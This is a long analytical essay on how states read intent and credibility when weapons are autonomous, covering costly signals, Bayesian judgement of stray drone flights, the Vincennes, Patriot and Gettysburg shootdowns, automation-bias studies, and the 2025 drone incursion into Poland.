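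The act must cost enough to deter a bluffer. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) states the condition that a bluffing state must prefer not to make the threat even if the rival would believe it. Suppose being believed is worth 20 to a resolved state, which cares a lot about the strait, and 5 to an unresolved state, which would like to control it but won't fight for it. Either state could send a crewed patrol at a cost of 10 or a drone at a cost of 2.

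| Act | Cost | Gain to a resolved state, if believed | Gain to an unresolved state, if believed | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed patrol | 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 5 − 10 = −5 | Only the resolved state |
| Drone flight | 2 | 20 − 2 = 18 | 5 − 2 = 3 | Both |

A rival that sees the patrol can conclude that the state is resolved, but it learns nothing about resolve from the drone, since either kind of state would have sent it. Any act that costs more than 5 and less than 20 would distinguish the two kinds of state. An act that costs more than 20 would not, because even the resolved state would stay at home.

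An uncrewed mission can still be a credible signal. Five drone flights cost as much as the patrol, and they are equally strong evidence if the rival knows that one state paid for all five. But the rival also has to know the price of each flight. If it wrongly believes that each one cost 10, it will take a bluff seriously.

Sterbenz and Trager use a distinction from the political scientist James Fearon between two kinds of costly signal. A state bears sunk costs whatever happens next, while tied hands hurt it only if it backs down. Moving an army to a border is largely a sunk cost. A public promise to defend the strait ties a leader's hands, because voters may punish a leader who breaks it. A small force stationed in an ally's territory, which strategists call a tripwire, does both. It costs money to keep there, and if an attacker kills the troops, their government will find it very hard to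 stay out of the war.

All of this assumes that somebody chose to accept the loss. If jamming sends an expensive drone into a hillside across the border, its owner loses a great deal of money without demonstrating any resolve. The official therefore has to judge whether anyone ordered the flight before asking what it shows about resolve.

### One stray flight, two answers

Probability theory gives a way to make that judgement and shows how easily a reasonable official can get it wrong. Suppose radar has picked up a flight across the border at night. (All figures are invented.) Before hearing of it, the official thought there was a 10% chance that the rival had planned an incursion that night. If the rival had planned one, there is a 60% chance that radar would show a flight like this. The official also needs to know the chance of seeing such a flight if no incursion was planned. Suppose it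 is 2% for a crewed aircraft, whose pilot can check a map and radio for help.

Over 1,000 such nights, the rival would have planned an incursion on 100, and the flight would appear on 60 of those. On the other 900 nights, an aircraft would stray across the border 2% of the time, or on 18 nights. The official would therefore see the flight on 78 nights, and it would be deliberate on 60 of them, or 77%.

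A drone that depends on satellite navigation, flying near a war in which both sides jam it, will stray far more often. Suppose the figure is 20%. Then the 900 innocent nights produce 180 stray flights instead of 18, and only 60 flights out of 240 are deliberate, or 25%. Bayes' theorem gives the same results in one line:

chance that the flight was deliberate = (0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × straying rate)

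An official who learned the job on crewed aircraft may apply the 2% straying rate to drones without noticing. That official will be fairly sure an act was deliberate when the same evidence makes an accident three times as likely as a deliberate act. The two explanations are equally likely when the straying rate is about 6.7%, so a government only needs to know whether the true rate for drones is well above or well below that.

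Besides changing the straying rate, removing the crew may make a rival more willing to send an aircraft over on purpose, because drones are cheap and nobody aboard can die. If that raises the official's starting estimate from 10% to 25%, and the straying rate stays at 20%, the final estimate rises to 50%. It can be true both that drone incursions are usually accidents and that drones are ideal for probing, so the estimate has to account for both.

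The calculation also shows that if the flight were just as likely with a plan as without one, seeing it should not change the official's estimate. Jervis argues that people often overlook this and count evidence as proof of their own theory when it fits another one equally well. In 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and they took the ships' course as confirmation. But ships on their way to invade Norway would have started out on the same course, and the invasion came as a surprise. Jervis thought they should have been a bit less confident in their original guess, though he did not think it was foolish.

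### Eight drones and one jammer

Suppose eight drones cross a border on the same night. People will say that one might be an accident, but surely not eight. Poland faced a similar question in September 2025, when a group of Russian drones entered its airspace.

The intuition rests on a calculation like this one. A single drone flight was three times as likely if the rival had planned an incursion (60%) as if it had not (20%). The official began with odds of 1 to 9 that the rival had planned one, and the first drone raises them to 3 to 9, or 25%, as before. If every further drone also triples the odds, eight drones multiply them by 6,561, to 729 to 1 in favour of a deliberate act, or 99.9%.

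That multiplication is valid only if each drone strays for a separate reason. A jammer that gives false positions to one drone will give them to every similar drone in range, so once the official knows that jamming diverted the first, they should expect the other seven to stray too. Suppose that on a night with no planned incursion there is a 20% chance that jamming pushes the whole group over the border, and that a planned incursion would send the whole group over 60% of the time. Then all eight drones crossing is three times as likely with a plan as without one, the same ratio as for a single drone, and the chance that the act was deliberate is still 25%.

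The number of drones does matter for ruling out independent breakdowns. If eight drones each had a separate 20% chance of straying, all eight would stray on the same night about once in 390,000 nights, so the official can disregard that explanation. The remaining explanations are an order or some other shared cause, either of which would move all eight at once. The chance that the act was deliberate therefore depends on how often some other shared cause moves the whole group. If that happens on 5% of innocent nights instead of 20%, the chance of a deliberate act is 57%.

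Besides a jammer, a shared faulty map or bad software update could have sent all eight drones across the border. So could a shared rule, such as one that sends them around any area where they detect air defences, if the detour happens to cross the border. In that case the drones are working properly and nobody has ordered an incursion, so the official is seeing eight instances of one delegated act.

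More drones of the same kind won't settle the matter. The official needs evidence that an order and a shared accident would produce at different rates:

- Jamming usually affects others as well. If airliners and ships nearby reported false positions at the same time, that favours the jammer. If a drone in the group that navigated by camera also crossed the border, that counts against it.
- Drones with false positions should begin to drift when they enter the jammed area, and in a similar direction. A planned route is more likely to lead somewhere useful, such as an airfield, or to pass between radars.
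- Wreckage may contain the route that somebody loaded before launch. A destination across the border would be hard to explain by jamming.
- Operators who have lost eight drones may try to recall them or ask each other what has happened, and the official's own side may intercept those messages.
- If the group crosses again on a night when nobody is jamming, jamming becomes a much poorer explanation.

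A clever rival could get round some of these tests by waiting for a night of heavy jamming to send the drones, or by doing the jamming itself. Each test still provides some evidence, because imitating an accident in every respect takes extra effort.

It may also matter whether a minister receives the evidence piece by piece or all at once. Jervis suggests that people find it easier to keep an established view when contradictory facts arrive one at a time, because they can explain each one away. A minister who reads on Tuesday that airliners are losing their position, and on Thursday that a drone's track drifted, may not change their mind, but the same facts are harder to dismiss when they are on one page beside the evidence for an order.

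### Leaving something to chance

Accidents make a rival's intentions harder to read, but the risk of an accident can also be part of a threat. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) discusses this in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". In nuclear strategy, if carrying out a threat would destroy the state that made it, nobody will believe that its leaders would choose to do so. But those leaders might create a *risk* of disaster and leave it in place until the other side gives way.

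The earlier numbers show why this can work. Suppose a state would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. No state would choose that war to gain 20. But a crisis with a 1% risk of that war has an expected loss of only 10, so a state that gains 20 from being believed might accept the risk, while a state that gains 5 would not. On this arithmetic, taking the risk distinguishes the two states, as the crewed patrol did, although a state that takes such risks often enough will eventually end up in a nuclear war.

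Delegating force to a machine seems to suit this kind of bargaining because it can put the outcome beyond a leader's control. Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that persuading others that a state would fight far from home requires having the intention, "even deliberately acquiring" it, and communicating it. A state can acquire such an intention by giving a machine orders that nobody can revoke.

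James Johnson's *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023) discusses Schelling's "little black box", a device that would launch a nuclear response automatically. From a rationalist point of view, the box makes the threat stronger. The other side knows what will trigger it and can't hope that a frightened president will hesitate, so it gains nothing by testing the president's resolve. The Soviet Union built a similar retaliatory system, Perimetr, known in the West as "Dead Hand".

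Johnson objects that a real box could fail. A cyberattack or false data might set it off when nobody has attacked, or stop it from working when somebody has, and no person could intervene. He concludes that the dangers outweigh any likely advantage in bargaining. But he also says that when the danger comes from something outside both leaders' control, the crisis is less of a contest of wills, and one of them may be able to step back with less damage to their reputation.

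### Does delegation strengthen a threat or blur it?

Most autonomous weapons are very different from a doomsday machine. Writers who study drones, uncrewed submarines and robot sentries disagree about how replacing people with these machines changes a threat, partly because they have different rivals in mind.

Sterbenz and Trager are the most optimistic about weapons that lower the cost of war, but only when a strong state threatens a weak one. In their model, a state is resolved if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of what it wants, is greater than the cost of war. Suppose a strong state has a 90% chance of winning something worth 10, so its expected gain is 9. If a war with crewed aircraft would cost it 12, its threat is empty. If autonomous weapons reduce the cost to 4, fighting is worthwhile, and a weak state that can make the same calculation has good reason to believe the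 threat. Sterbenz and Trager point out that the United States lost no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015.

This is consistent with the earlier example of the drone flight, which proved nothing because a state unwilling to fight could also have sent it at little risk. Here, weapons that reduce the losses from fighting make the state willing to fight, so its weak rival faces fewer bluffs. One disadvantage is that strong states may start making threats over matters they used to ignore. Sterbenz and Trager also expect them to rely more on their reputation for keeping their word, which gives both sides a reason not to back down and makes war more likely.

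Their conclusion about equally matched rivals is nearly the opposite. A rival that can bomb a state's cities can do it terrible harm in a war, however little the state's drones cost. Sending cheap drones to the border therefore shows hardly any willingness to suffer that harm. Sterbenz and Trager expect that, as machines take over more of the fighting, a government's decision to put its own people in danger will become an even stronger sign that it means what it says.

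In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) explores the same problem through hypothetical crises. In one, Congress presses for robotic sentries to replace the American troops on the border between the two Koreas. The troops could not stop an invasion by themselves, but "they can die heroically", as Schelling put it in a passage that Leys quotes, and their deaths would force an American president to respond. Losing robots would not create the same pressure, so South Korea might have less trust in the American promise to defend it after the change, even if the robots fought better.

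Leys considers restoring the lost credibility by programming the robots to attack North Korean targets automatically once enough troops had crossed the border. When they attacked, the robots would cut off all communication with American commanders so that nobody could call them back. But a software error or a large military exercise could then start the war the robots were meant to prevent.

Fewer deaths can also calm a crisis. Leys imagines an American drone ramming a Chinese one to protect a piloted aircraft. Both governments would probably find it easier to let the matter drop than if a pilot had died. Leys compares the American outcry when Iran detained ten US Navy personnel in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. But leaders who expect a muted reaction may send more patrols. Leys thinks autonomous weapons may make crises over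 disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous".

*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) focuses more on what each side knows about the machines than on what the machines cost. Sacks, a US Marine Corps reserve officer, imagines a blockade by autonomous vessels that attack anything within a set distance. The kind of threat they pose depends on whether they behave predictably and whether their owner has made that clear.

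| | The owner has convinced the rival that the vessels are reliable | The owner has not |
|---|---|---|
| The vessels behave predictably | Tripwire: both sides know what crossing the line will do | One-sided uncertainty: the owner knows, the rival has to guess |
| The vessels do not behave predictably | Bluff: the rival trusts a reliability that does not exist | Brinkmanship: neither side knows what will happen |

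Sacks considers the tripwire the most stable of the four, but uses the word differently from Leys. Leys means soldiers whose deaths would anger the public enough to drag their country into war. Sacks means software that fires when a rival crosses a line, which depends on the rival knowing what the software will do.

That is difficult to arrange. Sacks suggests that a state could show determination by openly switching its weapons to autonomous mode, but a vessel looks the same from outside in either mode, and a state can announce the switch without making it. Johnson's earlier article, *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, describes the same problem with nuclear forces. A state might delegate decisions to machines to show resolve, but it would struggle to prove before a crisis that it had done so, and a threat can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. The article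 adds that the machines may miss a rival's attempts to de-escalate, as a wargame at the RAND research institute tentatively suggested.

A threat also has to come with a promise that the rival will be safe if it complies. Delegation looks weakest here, because being unable to recall a weapon makes the threat believable but also stops the rival from believing the promise. In another of Leys's scenarios, the United States sends autonomous submarines to sink Chinese warships and then loses contact with them because each side has destroyed the other's satellites. The two governments agree a ceasefire, but a submarine that is still out of contact sinks a cruiser. The Americans have to admit that they can't recall the others, and China breaks off the talks.

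These arguments agree more than they first appear to. Delegation strengthens a threat most when the rival can see the line and knows what will happen if it crosses, and when the machine reliably does nothing unless the line is crossed. An uncrewed boat patrolling in peacetime under a secret rule meets none of those conditions. None of the writers offers much evidence from real crises. Leys calls the scenarios illustrative, and Johnson admits that his argument is mostly deductive. Sterbenz and Trager mainly consider a state that has autonomous weapons facing one that doesn't, a situation that no longer describes Russia and Ukraine.

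Jervis's ninth hypothesis also poses a problem for threats that rely on chance. Such a threat works only if the rival believes that the other government could lose control of events. Johnson notes that leaders tend to overestimate both their own control over a crisis and their adversaries' control. A leader who does both will underestimate the risk and may not back down. If the other government's automated system then fires, the leader is likely to think that government decided to fire.

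Leys describes one way a state could use a rival's claim of malfunction to avoid escalating, even if it doesn't believe the claim. In this scenario, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet carrying several politicians, and Moscow says that the automatic targeting system may have malfunctioned, which nobody can check. Turkey demands American military action. Washington, which doesn't want to fight Russia, can treat the explanation as true and ask for inspections and the withdrawal of the batteries instead. It could also decide that its credibility requires a strike, whatever the cause.

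## Judging hostile intent through air defence systems

An air-defence crew may have only minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, whereas a government investigating an incident can collect wreckage and wait for a better explanation. The crew sees the aircraft as a symbol and some numbers on a screen. Software calculates most of the numbers and sometimes adds a label such as "missile". The crew therefore relies partly on its own machines to judge an adversary, and it can go wrong by trusting them too much or by not looking at them closely enough.

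### From radar echo to missile launch

A radar sends out pulses and detects their echoes. A single echo gives little more than a position. A computer links the echoes from successive sweeps into a track, gives the track a number, and works out course and speed from the changes in position. A track is already an inference, and if two ships give the same aircraft different numbers, a crew can attribute one aircraft's behaviour to another.

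Next the crew tries to identify the track. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment transmits a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. A correct encrypted reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders fail and pilots switch them off. The crew also checks whether the aircraft is in an airway, whether it matches a scheduled flight, and whether it is using a military radar. A person or a program then labels the track as friendly, unknown or hostile.

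If the label is worrying, the crew broadcasts warnings. It may also point its missile-guidance radar at the aircraft, which a military pilot would probably notice. Finally, a commander decides whether to fire. In an automatic mode, the system fires unless somebody stops it.

### What counts as hostile intent

Rules of engagement are the orders that set out when armed forces may use force. They distinguish a hostile act, an attack already under way, from hostile intent, which American standing rules define as the threat of imminent force. A commander infers hostile intent from what a craft is doing, what it could do next and what has happened nearby, and may then fire first without establishing what anyone actually intends.

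The US Navy relied more on this test after May 1987, when an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 of its crew. Iraq said the pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian tanker. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes the revised rules that followed. They stressed that commanders did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. A notice that September warned pilots that flying in a threatening manner, or failing to answer a request for identification, could put their aircraft at risk.

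Under the notice, a pilot's silence counted as a sign of hostile intent. The more harmless pilots who would also fail to answer, the weaker that sign is.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civilian airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. About seven minutes after first detecting the airliner, the Vincennes fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system at sea, and investigators used its data tapes to compare what the system recorded with what the crew remembered.

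As the aircraft crossed the coast, an operator first labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Another operator queried its transponder and reported a Mode II reply, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The tapes show that the airliner was sending only a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The second operator had aimed the query equipment at the area around the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so the Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

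A crew member also checked the airline timetable and found no match. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history of the incident, blames the dark control room, a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's 27-minute departure delay. Soon the large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, showed the track tagged "F-14".

By the time of launch, the ship's records and the crew's beliefs described two different aircraft.

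| | What the records show | What the crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III only | Mode II, the F-14 code |
| Altitude | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Path | Inside the airway, 3 to 4 miles off its centre | Leaving its route for an attack position |

The warnings reflected the same assumption. One, sent when the aircraft was 20 miles away, began "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who heard it would have had no reason to reply. Other warnings addressed an "unknown aircraft" and gave its position, but Cox notes that the ship made none of its calls on the air traffic control frequencies, which the pilot was using for much of the flight. The crew then treated the lack of a reply as evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

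There are two explanations for why trained people reported a descent while their consoles showed a climb. A medical team that advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that once the operator reporting the altitude was sure an F-14 was attacking, stress and fatigue led him to see what an attacking F-14 would do. In Cox's more mechanical explanation, the captain asked about track 4474, an old number for the airliner. The computer had since reassigned that number to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman that was descending towards its carrier, so the answer he got was correct for that jet but not for the airliner.

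The inquiry's timeline partly supports Cox. About two minutes before launch, an operator briefly selected track 4474, which by then belonged to something 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, almost exactly the speed the crew later remembered. Its altitude was 11,900 feet, though, so the mix-up explains the speed better than the height. The two explanations are compatible, since a reused number could have started the error and expectation would explain why the officer advising the captain passed it on without glancing at the console in front of him.

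Captain Rogers later listed his reasons for treating the aircraft as hostile. Four were about Iran rather than this aircraft: F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas, Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April, and there had been intelligence warnings of trouble over the 4 July weekend and after a recent Iraqi victory. Other reasons were true of the aircraft but fitted an airliner equally well. For instance, it was heading towards the ship because the ship was almost underneath the airway. The Mode II code and the descent would have been strong evidence of an attack, but both reports were wrong.

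Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they probably made no difference, because without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile" and closing fast. General George Crist of US Central Command wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system, but that he acted prudently based on what he had heard.

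Crowe told reporters that the captain never received clear evidence that the aircraft had *not* come to join the battle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. This reasoning put the burden of proof on the airliner's crew, who did not know there was a battle and had few ways to show they were not joining it.

Another American captain correctly identified the same aircraft. Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides heard that it was an F-14, pointed a missile radar at it and saw no reaction. He noticed that it was climbing steadily and emitting no fighter radar signals, and decided that it was an airliner. The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, because the Sides was not in the gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it. But Cox reports that Carlson kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed that the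 Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had better information than he did.

Some later accounts overstate what Aegis could do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The inquiry does not support that. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Aegis recorded a climbing track with a Mode III code, and people had to work out what that meant. Even the altitude was hard to use, because the captain's large screens could not display it in real time.

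### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error and established practice was to leave the automatic settings on.

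According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 findings, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew queried the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no answer, probably because the equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide what to do. Their rules allowed them to defend themselves against such a missile, and they fired.

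The software misclassified the jet partly because its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. The inquiry also found that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

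The Vincennes crew expected an attack, even though the ship's recorded data were correct. Someone had built a similar expectation into the Patriot battery's software long before the Tornado took off, and the crew accepted the software's classification.

The US Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, noted that the system's error rate looked low only when measured against all coalition sorties. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties during the war, or about one in 20,000. But they engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so nearly one in five of their eleven targets was a friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control over a system designed for much heavier missile attacks.

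All the aircraft in these cases had people aboard, so the cases show how crews misread human intent through their own automation. They are only indirect evidence about how people read an enemy's automated systems. They also show how a label can stop a crew from considering intent. A crew can radio an approaching aircraft to ask about its pilot's intentions, but it can't do this with a missile, so once the screen labels a target as a missile, the crew only has to decide whether to shoot it down.

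The US Navy made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in December 2024. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that they had taken for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts. Both people aboard the jet survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data link which shares positions between friendly forces had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that the link and the IFF were working. They called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Times (2025), a harsher judgement than Fogarty's on the Vincennes.

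### When nobody is aboard to answer

Several of the usual checks are weaker when the approaching craft has no crew. A drone may carry no radio that can receive a spoken warning. It may also fail to react to a missile radar because it has no detector, which would have misled Carlson, who took the lack of reaction as a sign of an airliner. The drone's operators could answer for it if they have a working link to it, are listening on the right frequency, and can say something the defending crew has reason to believe.

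The hostile-intent test can still work because it depends on whether force is imminent. A captain facing an uncrewed boat can judge that without knowing why the boat turned, by looking at its course, its speed, whether it seems to carry explosives, and whether boats like it have attacked ships before.

In a ship's log, "displayed hostile intent" means only that the boat looked about to do harm. The official term may mislead readers far from the scene, just as "It's trying to ram us" might.

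A mistaken shot also does less harm if the aircraft is uncrewed. Suppose that waiting would lead to 37 deaths if the aircraft is an attacker, as on the Stark, and that firing would kill 290 people if it is an airliner. Counting only lives, firing is the better choice when the chance of an attack is above 290 ÷ (290 + 37), or about 89%. If the aircraft is uncrewed, a mistaken shot kills nobody, so firing is the better choice at almost any serious chance of attack. This calculation leaves out the political consequences of destroying another state's property. It also assumes that the crew knows the aircraft is uncrewed, but the Gettysburg's crew wrongly thought they were firing at something uncrewed.

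States will probably lose drones in encounters where a crewed aircraft would have got another warning, so a state whose drone is shot down should be careful about concluding that the other side wants a fight.

Crews can also make the opposite mistake and let an attacker through because they take it for a friend. American officials at first suggested that this had happened on 28 January 2024, when a drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40. They thought the defenders might have confused it with an American drone returning at about the same time. This was plausible because drones look alike on radar and a base that flies its own expects some to return. But press accounts of an initial military assessment soon suggested that the base had probably not detected the attacking drone at all, perhaps because it flew too low.

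If so, nobody at Tower 22 misjudged anyone's intent, because they had no track to judge. The early account, in which an enemy drone passed for a friendly one, is still better known, but it should not be cited as an established example of that mistake.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

The Patriot crews and the Vincennes crew made nearly opposite errors. Researchers call the first automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, and the second algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

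Horowitz and Kahn looked for both in an online experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. Then they saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in training, and whether it was right.

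People who knew a little about AI followed its advice most often. The chance of switching after AI advice was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little learning makes people overconfident. Participants also switched more often when the task was harder and when the adviser had undergone more testing.

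Switching does not necessarily show bias, however. In the practice rounds, people got an average of 2.65 aircraft right out of 5, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the survey participants switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. In a statistical model that included only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, skill in practice and background in AI, the rates were about 18% and 8%.

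The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in training, and whether the adviser was human hardly mattered to them. In the comparison group, neither factor made a reliable difference. The study suggests that training helps, but it cannot show which part of being a cadet made the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against the comparison group's 52%. They also took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar, and they knew that they might one day do this kind of work.

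The other main result looks less secure. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of cases, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The public sample of 702 people, with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, should produce about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. The study counts 1,592, so it seems to include every such round, even those where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A person who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept their answer would then count as averse to algorithms. If the 45% counted only real rejections, people would have turned down nine out of ten correct recommendations, since the advice was right about half the time, and that is hard to believe.

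The finding about wrong advice does not depend on this count, since the model uses only the rounds where the AI was wrong. But both studies measure how people treat their own side's adviser when they look at pictures of aircraft. No lives depended on the answers, and participants did not have to say what the pilot or the pilot's government wanted. The results are more relevant to the Patriot crews' kind of error than to the Vincennes, where a misdirected query started the trouble and crew members then believed each other.

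### A chatbot and a Chinese ship, 2026

A crew can now be misled by a machine that isn't part of the weapon. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed in September that the report was false.

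In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) describes CNN's account, which is based on four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to write up the result in the standard military intelligence format. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

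In one source's opinion, the episode "almost started a war", though boarding a merchant ship does not necessarily lead to one. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its requests for comment.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks the case looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right about the analyst, although nobody has reported what reasons the analyst had for doubt. It fits the other people involved less well. A commander who read the report may not have known that a chatbot was involved, and people can't over-trust a machine they don't know about. Such a commander trusted the report's familiar format, much as Rogers trusted officers he knew to be reliable. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford wargaming expert and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence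 officers have always failed to pass on their uncertainty. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

The mistake was about a cargo rather than the behaviour of an enemy machine, but it belongs here because it shows how a false fact can lead people to infer a false intent even when they have no bias about motives. If a Chinese ship really were carrying nuclear weapon parts into a war zone, it would be sensible to suspect that somebody in China had decided to send them. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, the officials had enough time for somebody to ask where the claim came from.

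### Reading the other side's air defence

When a battery fires, the people it fires at have to work out why, and they know even less than its crew. Iran faced this problem in 1988, when the United States shot down Flight 655. Cox reports that Iranians still believe the attack was deliberate. It is understandable that they doubt it was a mistake, because the ship that mistook the Airbus for a fighter was the most sophisticated air-defence ship in the world. The more capable a system looks from outside, the harder it may be to accept that its crew made a mistake.

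The first American statements can't have helped. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows that Crowe described an aircraft diving at high speed outside its air corridor. Fogarty's inquiry contradicted every part of that description. Crowe was repeating the crew's errors, but his account must have looked like a cover story to an Iranian official who knew the flight had been routine. Some Americans were just as ready to suspect a plot. Cox records rumours that Iran had filled the airliner with corpses to discredit the United States.

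The roles were reversed on 20 June 2019, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. The Guards' commander called the shootdown a clear message to America. Another senior officer said Iran had chosen not to fire at a crewed American patrol aircraft flying nearby.

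President Trump publicly doubted that Iran had meant to fire. He told reporters that he found it "hard to believe it was intentional" and suggested that somebody "loose and stupid" was responsible. On this theory, someone had ordered the battery to fire without the authority of Iran's leaders, so the launch was not a malfunction but still did not show what the government wanted. This is the opposite of the usual error that Jervis described, in which officials see a rival as more disciplined than it is.

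Trump's remark is weak evidence of what he believed, because a president who doesn't want a war has a reason to blame a junior officer, as Washington does in Leys's scenario of the Russian battery and the Turkish jet. Trump also said it made a big difference that nobody had been aboard the drone. He approved strikes on Iran and then called them off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Iran's claim of responsibility isn't conclusive either, because a force that has fired by mistake may prefer to look bold. But Iran's two statements were specific and quick, so it is more likely that the shot was ordered.

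His theory described something that does happen. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, a Revolutionary Guards battery near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed 176 people. Iran denied it for three days before admitting it. Its investigators later blamed a crew who had not realigned their radar after moving the battery, misidentified the airliner, and fired without the permission they needed. On the first day, outside observers could have distinguished that explanation from a deliberate order only by the lack of any apparent reason for Iran to destroy an airliner leaving its own capital.

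Observers judging Iran's intent in shooting down the Global Hawk could ask who gained from it and compare what the Revolutionary Guards said with what Iran did next. An official who finds a foreign drone on the wrong side of a border often has less evidence, with no claim of responsibility and no obvious motive.

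## Deciding whether a stray drone was sent on purpose

Polish officials faced that problem on the night of 9 September 2025. Russia was attacking western Ukraine when one of its drones crossed into Poland at about 11:30 p.m. Others followed until 6:30 a.m. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) reports that Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three and that nobody was hurt. Michigan Public (2025) called it the first time NATO fighters had engaged enemy targets in allied airspace.

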